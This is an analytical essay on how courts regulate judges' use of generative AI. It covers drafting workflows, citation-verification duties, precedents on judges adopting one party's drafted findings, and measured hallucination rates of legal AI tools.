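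Schlegel sets out a ten-phase workflow in which the court decides before AI drafts the ruling. In the opening phase, chambers read the briefs and record, do preliminary research and settle the direction of the review, all without AI. The AI tool then writes a neutral memo without conclusions. It drafts a ruling only after the court has taken a position, using a prompt with a blank space for the reasons. AI reviews the draft, and then a person checks the citations and the record.

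Following this sequence reduces the risk that a fluent draft will determine the judge's decision. Schlegel's guide ends with a checklist of eleven boxes, from reading the filings to completing the human cite-check. The checklist doesn't specify who should tick the boxes, so a clerk could complete all of it. A judge's sign-off on the opening phase would be better evidence that the judge had settled the direction before drafting began, though it would still depend on the judge's honesty.

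### Cost and box-ticking

Wingate's procedure requires at least two law clerks. Hoeflich (2025), in *Judges, Judicial Ethics, and AI*, thinks it reasonable to expect judges with clerks to verify every citation, but notes that many state judges have overburdened clerks or none. Checking every authority that lawyers cite would take money and staff that court systems may not have. Schlegel makes a similar complaint about technology. He wishes every court had a technologist and a budget for a specialised legal model, but writes that this is "not the reality for most courts today".

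One reply is that AI saves enough time to make up for the checking. New York's courts tested four AI research platforms in 2024 with nearly 100 judges, court attorneys, clerks and librarians. They generally agreed that the time saved on preliminary research would probably offset the time spent reviewing results and correcting errors. Rodriguez was more optimistic. He gave an AI tool the material for a 130-page ruling he had already written himself, and estimated that with AI he could have issued a validated ruling in two months instead of ten.

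These are users' estimates, and they apply only when the judge used AI. If the invented cases come from a lawyer's brief, the judge has to do the extra checking without having saved any time. A judge working alone still has time for a modest check, since looking up twenty cases at two minutes each takes forty minutes. This confirms that the cases exist, but reading them closely enough to confirm what they decided would take much longer.

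Another objection is that written checks become a formality. Anyone can tick a box marked "citations verified" without verifying them, and a person who has ticked it two hundred times without finding an error will be tempted to skip the check. Wingate's printouts are harder to fake than a tick, because producing them means finding the cases, but they don't prove that anyone read them. A clerk could mark the passage that supports each citation, which would be better evidence but would take more work.

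A checklist could also weaken responsibility if a judge came to treat it as a complete defence. A judge who signed an order with a false citation might argue that chambers had completed every required step, whereas under a responsibility clause alone the judge would be responsible however much checking took place. New York and Kerala reduce this risk by keeping a responsibility clause alongside the detailed rules.

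### Outdated rules and hidden use

When Delaware's highest court adopted an interim AI policy in October 2024, it argued that technical detail could make the guidance outdated "within days", according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Judges, Law Clerks Cleared to Use Generative AI Tools* (2024). New York's policy illustrates the problem. Its list of approved products describes Copilot Chat as running on GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months before the policy took effect.

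This objection is stronger against rules about tools than against rules about sources. An instruction to print every cited case would have made sense before chatbots existed and will still make sense when the current ones are gone. New York put its product list in an appendix that it can update without rewriting the policy. But the statement that general-purpose programs are unsuitable for legal research is in the main text, so it may be harder to keep current.

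The objection to bans is that they encourage people to hide their AI use. Ball calls it "naive" to ban language models or to assume nobody will use them. An intern who is breaking a ban has good reason to keep quiet rather than ask the judge for help with a doubtful result. Neals's intern did keep quiet, though one case can't show that the ban was the cause. Staff may also break a ban by accident. New York's committee rejected a ban on AI in lawyers' court papers partly because AI is now so common in software that people can use it without knowing.

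Neals could reply that he doesn't rely on the ban alone, since his reviewers should catch an invented case from any source. That answer works for false citations, but if someone secretly asked a chatbot how to resolve the case, the reviewers might find nothing wrong with the draft.

### Automated citation checkers

Software may be the best answer to the cost objection. A simple citation checker extracts each citation from a draft and looks it up in a database of real cases. It doesn't generate text, so it can identify a missing case quickly and cheaply. But it will accept a real case cited for something the court never decided.

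Checking whether a case supports a statement requires some interpretation. Newer tools use AI for this, so they can hallucinate too. The New York State Unified Court System's annual report cites a 2024 study in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its responses and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported one. They tested answers to research questions, using products that are now two years old, so the figures are not error rates for current citation checkers.

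Even when an AI tool has a low error rate, a person still needs to check its output. After Wingate disclosed that a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, a company spokesperson told FedScoop that the tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day and advised users to check its work. The statement didn't define the measure. If each citation independently had a 1.84% chance of being wrong, an order with twenty citations would contain at least one error about 31% of the time (1 − 0.9816²⁰ ≈ 0.31).

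Wingate mentions in a footnote that his chambers' cite-checking tool contains AI and that his clerks verify its work. Schlegel also follows the AI review with a human one. The checking can end there because a person who reads the relevant passage in the case itself no longer depends on a program's description of it.

A useful written rule would tell the clerk to open every case, including the ones that the program has passed. A rule that requires only "human review" would also allow the clerk to open only the cases that the program flagged. Suppose the program misses one invented case in ten, and a clerk who opens every case independently also misses one in ten. Together they will miss one in a hundred. If the clerk opens only the flagged cases, he or she will never see the invented cases that the program missed, and together they will miss at least one in ten.

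## The view that checking a ruling is not the same as deciding it

A judge could sign an accurate AI draft without reading it, accept all the blame for it, and still satisfy a clause that only assigns blame. Such a clause doesn't require the judge to have chosen the outcome, so it permits complete delegation. This is true even if no judge behaves this way and the AI draft is correct.

Written checks bring checking a ruling closer to deciding it, but the two remain different. A clerk who prints every cited case and compares every quotation can establish that the statements in a draft are true. But true statements can often support more than one outcome, and deciding a case means choosing one.

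Even under the English guidance, which goes well beyond assigning blame, a judge could comply without reading the ruling. A judge who read all the witness statements, had an assistant check the draft and then signed it unread would have met the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's requirements on both reading and accuracy. The guidance warns against using public chatbots for legal analysis but does not ban it.

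### Two judges with the same text

Suppose a mother asks a family court for permission to move abroad with her daughter, and the father objects. Under the law, the judge must put the child's welfare first, but the weighing is left to the judge. Judge A hears both parents, spends a day worrying about how the girl would keep seeing her father, concludes that the move is better for her, and has an AI tool put the reasons in order. Judge B hears an identical case, gives the tool the transcript and the reports, and asks it for a ruling. An assistant confirms every citation and page reference, and Judge B signs. By coincidence, the two rulings match word for word. Both allow the move, and neither contains a mistake.

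An appeal court could not tell the rulings apart, but the father is worse off before Judge B. He was entitled to have a judge consider why his daughter should stay, and nobody with authority to decide did so. Judge B would have signed a refusal too if the tool had drafted one, so the signature gives the father no extra reason to think the ruling is right. The difference may matter again if he returns in six months because the promised video calls have stopped. Judge A will remember how much the decision depended on them, while Judge B will have to look it up.

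The shared text probably includes a sentence such as "I have weighed the father's proposals with care." That is true of Judge A but not of Judge B, and nobody could tell which judge wrote it honestly by checking a legal database.

Where the law allows only one result, someone who cares only about results can fairly answer that the father lost nothing, since he received a correct ruling with sound reasons. In a relocation case, though, two careful judges could reach opposite conclusions, and an appeal court might uphold either. The law appoints a person to make that choice. Checking the ruling for errors can't show whether that person made it, because neither choice is an error.

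### American rulings written by lawyers

Courts had to distinguish signing a ruling from deciding a case long before language models existed. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer for a proposed order (a draft ruling for the judge to sign), and some have signed it unchanged. Losing parties have then argued on appeal that the judge never really decided the case.

One example is *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which the federal government wanted to undo a gas company's purchase of a rival pipeline. After the trial, the judge announced that the company had won, said he wouldn't write an opinion, and told its lawyers to prepare the findings. They submitted 130 findings of fact and one conclusion of law, all of which he adopted word for word.

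The Supreme Court described these findings as "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind" but "formally his", and said they would stand if the evidence supported them. The Court thus accepted, nearly sixty years before ChatGPT, that a text can legally belong to a judge even though somebody else did the thinking behind it. But the judge apparently chose the winner himself and left only the reasons to the lawyers. He had said from the bench that he had taken a "full, fair look at the evidence" and that the government had not proved its case.

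The justices disliked the practice. In a footnote they quoted the appeals judge J. Skelly Wright, who had told new judges that signing a lawyer's findings was "an abandonment of the duty and the trust" placed in them. The copying alone would not have been enough to reverse the ruling, but they reversed it on its merits because they concluded that the purchase might substantially lessen competition in California.

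In Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985), a woman said that a city had refused her a job because of her sex. The trial judge ruled for her using findings that her lawyer had drafted, so an appeal court examined those findings more strictly. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on judicial copying, reproduces the Supreme Court's ruling that even findings a judge adopts verbatim "are those of the court". An appeal court may therefore reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous, meaning that it is firmly convinced of a mistake.

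Under that rule, it hardly matters whether the judge thought about the findings, but the Court also looked at how he had worked. He had set out his essential findings in a memorandum before asking the lawyer for a draft, the city had responded to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from it. The justices therefore saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions". Schlegel's workflow, in which the court takes a position before AI drafts the ruling, could leave the same kind of evidence.

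Edits served a similar purpose in Andre v. Bendix (1985), another case in the LLRX collection. The trial judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of one party's brief, including its typing errors and its references to numbered "Facts" that the ruling did not contain. The winning side pointed to 94 places where the judge had changed the text. The appeal court accepted this as proof that the judge had at least read the brief, but still considered the findings inadequate.

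It contrasted an earlier case, Machlett Laboratories v. Techny Industries, where the appeal court had set aside an injunction because the trial judge did not read the findings entered in the court's name. Of these precedents, Machlett is the closest to the case of a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it. It suggests that such a ruling may be invalid even if a responsibility clause would permit it, though someone would first have to discover that the judge had not read the draft.

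In Bright v. Westmoreland County (2004), a federal appeals court accepted that a judge may adopt a party's proposed findings of fact after exercising independent judgment, but it would not condone an opinion that was essentially one side's draft. An opinion explains the result, and the court called opinions "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". An opinion written by AI can look like the same proof even if no judge has considered the claims that closely.

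### Crinion and Cojocaru

In Crinion v IG Markets (2013), the English Court of Appeal considered a judgment copied almost entirely from one side's submissions. IG Markets had sued a father and son over losses of more than €2 million on contracts for difference, a way of betting on price movements. The trial judge, Simon Brown, took the Word file of the closing submissions by IG's barrister, made some small changes and issued it as his judgment. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), the Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment came from that file. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) adds that the judge kept all the barrister's headings.

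The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports that the Crinions' appeal challenged how Brown had produced the judgment and did not deal with the underlying claims. They argued that he appeared to have abdicated his responsibility to think for himself. Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never seen a judgment based entirely on one side's submissions in this way.

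They still lost. The court asked whether Brown had performed his essential role and whether his reasons were clear enough, and with some hesitation decided yes on both. The few passages he had written himself were just enough to suggest that he had engaged with the defence. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the resulting rule. A judge may borrow even the reasoning that decides the case, with proper acknowledgement, but must make clear that he or she considered the opposing submissions and exercised independent judgment. McNall's statement about AI in his tax ruling addresses nearly the same test.

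Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital, decided in the same month, concerned a boy who suffered brain damage during birth. Justice Joel Groves had awarded him and his mother $4 million after a 30-day trial. Groves had copied 321 of the ruling's 368 paragraphs nearly verbatim from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). A provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because of the copying.

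The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. According to the headnote in its *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), the law presumes that judges have done their job with integrity. To overcome this presumption, the losing party needs cogent evidence that would persuade a reasonable person that the judge never engaged with the case independently. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* lists the factors a court should consider, including the complexity of the case, what the judge copied and how much, and how the copied text functions in the reasons.

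The court took Groves's rejection of some of the plaintiffs' key submissions as a sign that he had considered the issues independently. It gave no weight to his failure to name his source, since attributing a passage "tells us nothing" about whether the judge thought about it. Similarly, a note that AI wrote part of a ruling describes how the ruling was drafted but does not show whether the judge thought about the issues.

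The court then overturned most of the result, clearing the hospital, a nurse and two of the three doctors because the evidence did not show that their alleged failings had caused the injury. Only the third doctor remained liable, for failing to explain the risks of the planned birth adequately. Groves was therefore wrong about most of the defendants even though he had reached his own decision, unlike Judge B in the relocation case, who delegated the decision and made no mistake.

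Appeal courts seldom overturned a ruling only because the judge had copied one side's argument, since copying is ambiguous evidence. A judge who has thought hard about a case and agrees with one side may see no need to reword its argument, and the ruling can look the same as one by a judge who copied to avoid thinking. The courts generally gave the judge the benefit of the doubt, partly because a new trial would put both sides through the whole case again, perhaps for the same result.

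Courts were more willing to intervene when they could infer more about how the judge had worked. In Clifford v. Klein (1983), the judge asked only the winning party for findings and gave its lawyer no reasons to work from. Maine's highest court thought the evidence too extensive and complex for the lawyer to have guessed the judge's reasoning, so it sent the case back for new findings. ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, describes a Canadian case, Chang, in which the appeal court ordered a rehearing. The reasoning in Clifford applies well to AI, because if a judge's prompt for a complicated case contains no reasons, the reasons in the draft must have come from the tool.

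AI weakens one objection to copying, since a tool in chambers is not a party trying to win. The Supreme Court in Anderson worried that lawyers would exaggerate once they knew the judge favoured their side. But AI also removes the evidence on which the copying cases depended, because the losing party has no original to compare with the judgment. The Crinions could put the judgment next to the barrister's submissions and measure the overlap. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, remarked that technology had made such copying "seductively easy" to do and "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate, as UK Human Rights Blog records.

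The text of a ruling has also become weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case. Lord Justice Longmore hoped that any future judge who borrowed heavily from one side would also set out the other side's case and give reasons for rejecting it. In 2013 somebody had to think about the defence to write those paragraphs, but a language model can now add them in seconds.

In *Justice Shortchanged?*, Chong (2022) responded to Crinion by treating responsible judicial writing as an ethical obligation. In Chong's view, people expect judges who write a legal analysis to have deliberated critically from a neutral position, and crediting the source of a copied passage doesn't meet that expectation. This standard is stricter than the one the appeal courts applied, so a judge could breach it in a ruling that survives every appeal.

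### The Morgan cases

Appeal courts in the copying cases mostly had to infer what the judge had done. But in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court four times, the Secretary of Agriculture testified about his own decision. He had set the maximum rates that agents could charge on livestock sales at the Kansas City stockyards, under a statute that required a "full hearing". The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence.

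In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled that the agents must have a chance to prove this, and stated the principle that "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing, and his staff could sift and analyse the evidence. But the Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) repeats the condition that the deciding officer "must consider and appraise the evidence".

The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, to get its drift. He had read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and had discussed the proposed findings with his officials. He changed some of the rates but otherwise accepted the 180 findings they had prepared. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings".

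A judge who reads an AI draft, finds it persuasive and changes a few figures could say the same. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in 1938, mainly because the officials who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the agents had no chance to answer the findings before the order took effect. When the government asked for a rehearing, the justices also pointed out that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence", a standard he did not meet by reacting to somebody else's conclusions.

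A court could adapt part of this ruling to AI by showing both sides any machine-written summary or draft findings before it decides. The parties know the case and have a strong motive to look for errors, so they might notice a missing fact sooner than anyone in chambers. This would improve the court's decision without anyone having to ask what the judge was thinking.

Asking the judge directly is usually impossible. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), market agents challenged a new order by the Secretary of Agriculture, and their lawyers questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have faced those questions, writing that such questioning of a judge "would be destructive of judicial responsibility". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed officials to be questioned where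 there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

American law therefore requires deciders to consider the evidence but normally stops the losing party from finding out whether they did. There is good reason for this, because if every losing party could cross-examine the judge, cases would drag on and judges might decide them with cross-examination in mind. But the restriction also protects a judge who let a chatbot decide. A losing party who asked for the prompt history that Ball and Liberato want chambers to keep would probably face the same objection.

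### Rules that reserve work to the judge

Some instruments address the risk of delegation by naming work that the judge must do personally. The American interim guidance does this mildly, by cautioning against delegating core judicial functions. In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. Judge B would break this rule even while accepting full responsibility for the result, because the tool assessed the evidence.

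The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI tools. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

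Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves, and this one is looser than the Italian article. "Final" might cover only the approval at the end of a process that software otherwise carried out. "Human-driven" doesn't specify which human, so a decision a law clerk made with a chatbot could arguably qualify.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court applied a similar principle to a real ruling. A judge in Cartagena had upheld an order in January 2023 exempting an autistic boy from fees for his treatment. The ruling included questions the judge had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether autistic children were exempt from such fees.

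This looks like the legal issue in the case, so the boy's insurer might reasonably have wondered who had decided it. The Constitutional Court held that AI may support judges but must not replace human reasoning. It found that AI had not done so here, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT. The order of events mattered, as it did in Anderson. The court could examine that order partly because the judge had published the exchange. If the judge had asked the same questions privately, the court would have had no exchange to review.

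Under rules like these, a breach is easier to define than to detect. The rules also leave unclear how much thought a judge must give an AI tool's conclusion before agreeing with it counts as deciding. An Italian judge who reads a tool's assessment of a witness and agrees with it has arguably made the decision that Article 15 reserves for judges. Even a summary involves some assessment of the evidence, since the tool must choose which facts to include. A strict reading of the Italian rule could therefore prohibit summaries that the English guidance allows, while a lenient one might permit most of what Judge B did.

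### When checking amounts to deciding

Supporters of verification can reply that thorough checking already forces a judge to decide. The judge confirms that the cited cases exist, then asks whether the evidence supports each finding, whether the law leads from the findings to the result, and whether the losing side has a good answer. A judge who does all this has thought through the whole case, so it makes little difference who wrote the first draft. Cojocaru supports this reply. According to a passage quoted in BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying*, a judge may copy extensively from the parties' briefs and still assess all the issues comprehensively and impartially.

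The reply works well for narrow questions. Suppose the law gives an injured person three years to sue, and the draft rejects a claim filed after three years and two months. A judge who confirms both dates, reads the statute and looks for exceptions has decided the issue while checking it. The Canadian court likewise recognised that some issues are so clear that a judge can adopt one party's draft order without controversy.

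Checking a draft ruling works badly when the draft is plausible but leaves something out. Suppose a draft orders a tenant to leave because she repeatedly paid her rent late. It quotes the lease correctly, lists the right dates and cites genuine cases, but doesn't mention three emails in which the landlord agreed to later payment. A judge who starts with the draft and looks up the source of each sentence will confirm them all and may never open the emails.

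In this kind of checking, the judge starts from the draft and checks whether the record supports each statement. To find an omission, the judge has to start from the record and check whether the draft includes everything important. That requires a view about what is important, which a judge can't safely take from the draft. A duty to verify therefore amounts to a duty to decide only if it includes this second kind of checking. The English duty to read the underlying documents helps, since the judge would at least see the emails, but a judge who has already read a persuasive draft may not notice why they matter.

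The 130 findings in El Paso also show how a draft can answer the wrong question. Some of them stated that the smaller pipeline company could not have won a contract in California, financed the project or satisfied the regulators. The U.S. Supreme Court called these findings irrelevant. It reasoned that the company had affected competition merely by trying to enter the market, since El Paso had cut its price to one large customer from 40 to 30 cents per thousand cubic feet while the smaller company was competing for the contract. A clerk could have checked each of these findings against the trial record without discovering that they were irrelevant.

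A good lawyer makes such gaps easier to find, because the losing side's brief shows which points the ruling should address. Groves's reasons in Cojocaru contained no analysis of causation, and the defendants had lawyers who could pursue the case to Canada's highest court. A tenant without a lawyer might not know that the landlord's emails could be a defence. If she never mentions them and doesn't appeal, the omission may be visible only in the case file.

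Checking is also a poor substitute for deciding when a case depends on how much weight to give each consideration. In the relocation case, a judge can confirm that the mother has a job offer abroad and that the father sees his daughter every weekend, but cannot look up whether the job outweighs the weekends. A judge who starts from a draft may ask only whether its conclusion is acceptable. Because reasonable judges could go either way, that judge would accept the draft whether it allowed the move or refused it.

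In a passage that BC Injury Law quotes, the Canadian court said that judges who write out their reasons themselves are more likely to have thought the case through independently. Judges who edit a draft written by a clerk or a program lose some of that benefit. They could recover part of it by writing a short note before they open the draft, listing the disputed issues, a provisional answer to each and the evidence for that answer. Any issue in the note that the draft ignores would then stand out. The note could also serve as evidence of independent thought, as the memorandum did in Anderson, though a judge in a hurry could write it after reading the draft.

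## What a judge has to check

A judge who has personally decided a case still has to check the draft before signing it. Some of the checks are much harder than others. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, but determining whether a conclusion follows from the evidence requires a judge's training.

### Seven steps

Verification has seven steps. The October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary touches on all of them, mostly in warnings about the errors AI makes.

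| Step | What the checker does | Nearest wording in the English guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks up the citation | Warning about fictitious cases, citations and legislation |
| The quotation is accurate | Compares it with the original | Warning about fictitious quotes |
| The source supports the proposition | Reads the passage in context | Warning about misleading information on the law "or how it might apply" |
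| It is still good law | Looks for later rulings and amendments | Warning about out-of-date information; advice to use "maintained" sources |
| Nothing important is missing | Starts from the record and the losing side's arguments | Warning that information may be incomplete |
| The facts match the record | Compares each finding with the evidence | Warning about factual errors; duty to read the underlying documents |
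| The conclusion follows | Works through the reasoning | Remark that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" |

English judges therefore have a good list of possible errors, but they are told only that accuracy "must be checked". Most of the steps test whether a statement is true, so "accuracy" describes them well, but it doesn't clearly cover weak reasoning or omissions, such as the landlord's emails left out of the eviction draft.

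A judge can easily overlook the step of checking that a case is still good law, because an outdated case passes all the checks above it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model answered a law school exam by applying the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A clerk who looked up the case would have found it, and it would have supported the model's account of the doctrine. Commercial databases include a citator, which shows how later courts have treated a case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that CourtListener, a large free database of American rulings, lacks this information.

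The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), written for American state courts, lists checking citations, verifying factual claims and "critically analyzing any conclusions". This list covers the final step more directly than the English guidance does. But the consortium scales the scrutiny to the risk. It treats drafting an opinion as a moderate risk, for which a person must verify the citations and ensure accuracy and quality. It treats uses that may affect someone's rights as high-risk and requires human "ultimate decision-making" for them. Most opinions affect someone's rights, so a judge could put the same draft in either category.

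The Judicial Council of California asks judges to take reasonable steps but doesn't list any. Irish guidelines urge judges to check a chatbot's information independently before relying on it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI ‘red flags’ for judges* (2025). Spain's judicial council has been stricter since January 2026. No AI text may enter a ruling there without the judge's "critical, complete, and personal validation", according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. "Personal" means the judge must do the checking, and "complete" presumably covers every step, though a judge would have to work out what the steps are. Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026) reports that the second edition of the Canadian guidelines has an appendix with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate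 uses of AI. These examples classify the judge's tasks rather than the checks.

Courts are often more specific with lawyers. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces, and threaten to end the case of anyone who doesn't. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings (a court's decisions on points of law) are not fabricated. A federal appeals court now requires human review of every filing prepared with AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

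### The two errors in H. C. v. Contreras

An invented case and a misread statute can appear within a few lines of each other, but they need quite different checks. *H. C. v. Contreras*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 28 May 2026, began when a mother in Fresno County asked for a restraining order to protect her young son from his father, who she said had hit the boy.

After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief with both kinds of error. To explain what counts as disturbing someone's peace, it cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788, a case that doesn't exist. It also wrongly claimed that abuse under section 6203 of the state's Family Code must put the victim in reasonable apprehension of imminent serious bodily injury. The mother's lawyer told the court about both.

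Judge Irene Luna then refused the order in a ruling that reproduced these passages almost word for word. The ruling also repeated the brief's missing space after a section symbol, which the appeal court took as a sign of copying and pasting. The appeal court didn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether the case came from a chatbot, but the same checks would have caught the errors either way.

A search for the citation would have exposed the invented case. The citation also looked wrong because it placed a 2005 case in the fifth series of California's appeal reports, which were still in their fourth series in 2010. A search by name would have been less reliable because there is a real *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, from 2004. A hurried clerk who found it might have corrected the reference and moved on. The clerk would have had to open the case to learn that it concerned a father's request to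 change a custody order and didn't apply.

No search would have exposed the misreading of section 6203. The section exists and contains the words about reasonable apprehension, but they are the third of four alternatives, any of which counts as abuse. The others are intentionally or recklessly causing or trying to cause bodily injury; sexual assault; and behaviour that a court could prohibit under section 6320. A program that checked the section number would have passed the citation, and so might one that compared the phrase with the statute. To catch the error, somebody had to read the whole list and notice that its items were alternatives.

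The difference mattered because the mother alleged that the father had hit the boy. If he had hit the boy intentionally and injured him, that was abuse under the first alternative, whether or not the boy feared serious injury.

The two texts, as the appeal court quotes them, also differ by a word that the court doesn't discuss. In the brief, the fear had to be "objectively reasonable", while in the ruling it had to be only "reasonable". If someone in chambers made that change, they edited the sentence without comparing it with the statute.

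The trial court had another opportunity to find the errors. Nine days after its tentative ruling of 18 December 2024, the mother asked for a statement of decision, but the court never replied. In a statement of decision, a California trial judge explains the factual and legal basis for the result, and preparing one lets the judge correct mistakes before they become final.

The California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and directed that a new judge take over the case. It applied *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, another 2026 decision, which treats material reliance on invented cases as an abuse of discretion. It did not find that the father had abused his son, and it accepted that a judge applying genuine law might still refuse the order. A doctor the mother had retained thought an injury to the boy's neck was consistent with both abuse and the father's explanation, so a judge applying the correct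 law would still have to decide which account to believe.

### A calculation with thirty citations

The risk of a false citation grows with the length of the draft. Suppose a draft has 30 citations, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one false citation:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

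Now suppose that a check catches 90% of false citations. The chance that any particular citation is false and survives the check falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in the draft falls to about 3%:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

A court that issued 1,000 such rulings would expect about 260 to contain a false citation without the check and about 30 with it.

This assumes that every citation carries the same risk, that errors and missed errors occur independently, and that the check introduces no mistakes of its own. Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A chatbot that invents a case on an obscure point may well invent two more on the same point. Errors would then cluster, so fewer than 26% of drafts would contain one, but the bad drafts would contain several. Clustering helps an attentive checker, who can treat one invented case as a reason to recheck all the other citations.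 It doesn't help a hurried checker, because someone who skips one citation will probably skip those near it.

The 90% also applies only to the kind of error the check looks for, so a clerk who catches nine in ten citations to nonexistent cases may still miss every misread statute.

### Measured error rates

Recent measurements suggest that 1% is optimistic for some chatbots. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, on the same assumptions, a draft with 30 citations would have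 an 87% chance of including at least one false citation. The result is evidence that newer models can be worse than older ones, but GPT-5.1 is no longer current, so its rate may not match what a judge would see today.

The same researchers tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some actual AI-generated descriptions of cases, and gave GPT-5 search tools to find the mistakes. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them, below the 90% in the calculation. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

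A check of that quality, applied to drafts with GPT-5.1's error rate, would still leave a false citation in about 27% of 30-citation drafts, roughly the same share as in the example before any checking. The comparison is rough because the 84.4% covers kinds of error that the 6.57% leaves out.

Specialised legal tools are harder to assess. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark published in October 2025, lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. On a combined score that also counted the quality of the sources, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. A person's unaided research is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a machine's. But these scores can't be used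 in the 30-citation calculation, because an answer can lose marks for being wrong or incomplete without citing an invented case.

Judges who use the biggest legal databases learn little from this benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part, and Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication. The best-known figures for Westlaw and Lexis still come from the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which tested products that have since changed. Errors have continued. In April 2026 a court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, though one brief doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

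Some evidence suggests that a tool that retrieves real sources can keep errors down. LLRX describes a randomised trial in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, had about as many hallucinations in their work as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

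Many of the errors that reach court involve cases that exist. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, or 42%, somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. The true share may be higher, since a misdescribed case is harder to notice than a nonexistent one.

### Whether rarer errors justify lighter checks

The argument for lighter checks is mostly about time. If 1% of citations are false and a clerk takes two minutes to look up each one, the clerk will find one false citation for every three hours and twenty minutes of work, on average. If the rate falls to 0.1%, each discovery will take more than 33 hours. A busy court could reasonably think that the clerk should spend those hours reading evidence. LLRX also recommends scaling the effort to the complexity and risk of the task, but it calls for some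 checking of all AI output.

But a rarer error may also be easier to miss, because people stop expecting it. Dixon and the other Sedona authors warn judges about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer without validating it. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium blames overreliance partly on AI's polished and authoritative presentation. Neither group measured how alert judges or clerks remain after months of clean drafts. A court could measure this fairly cheaply by planting false citations in practice drafts and counting how many its staff catch.

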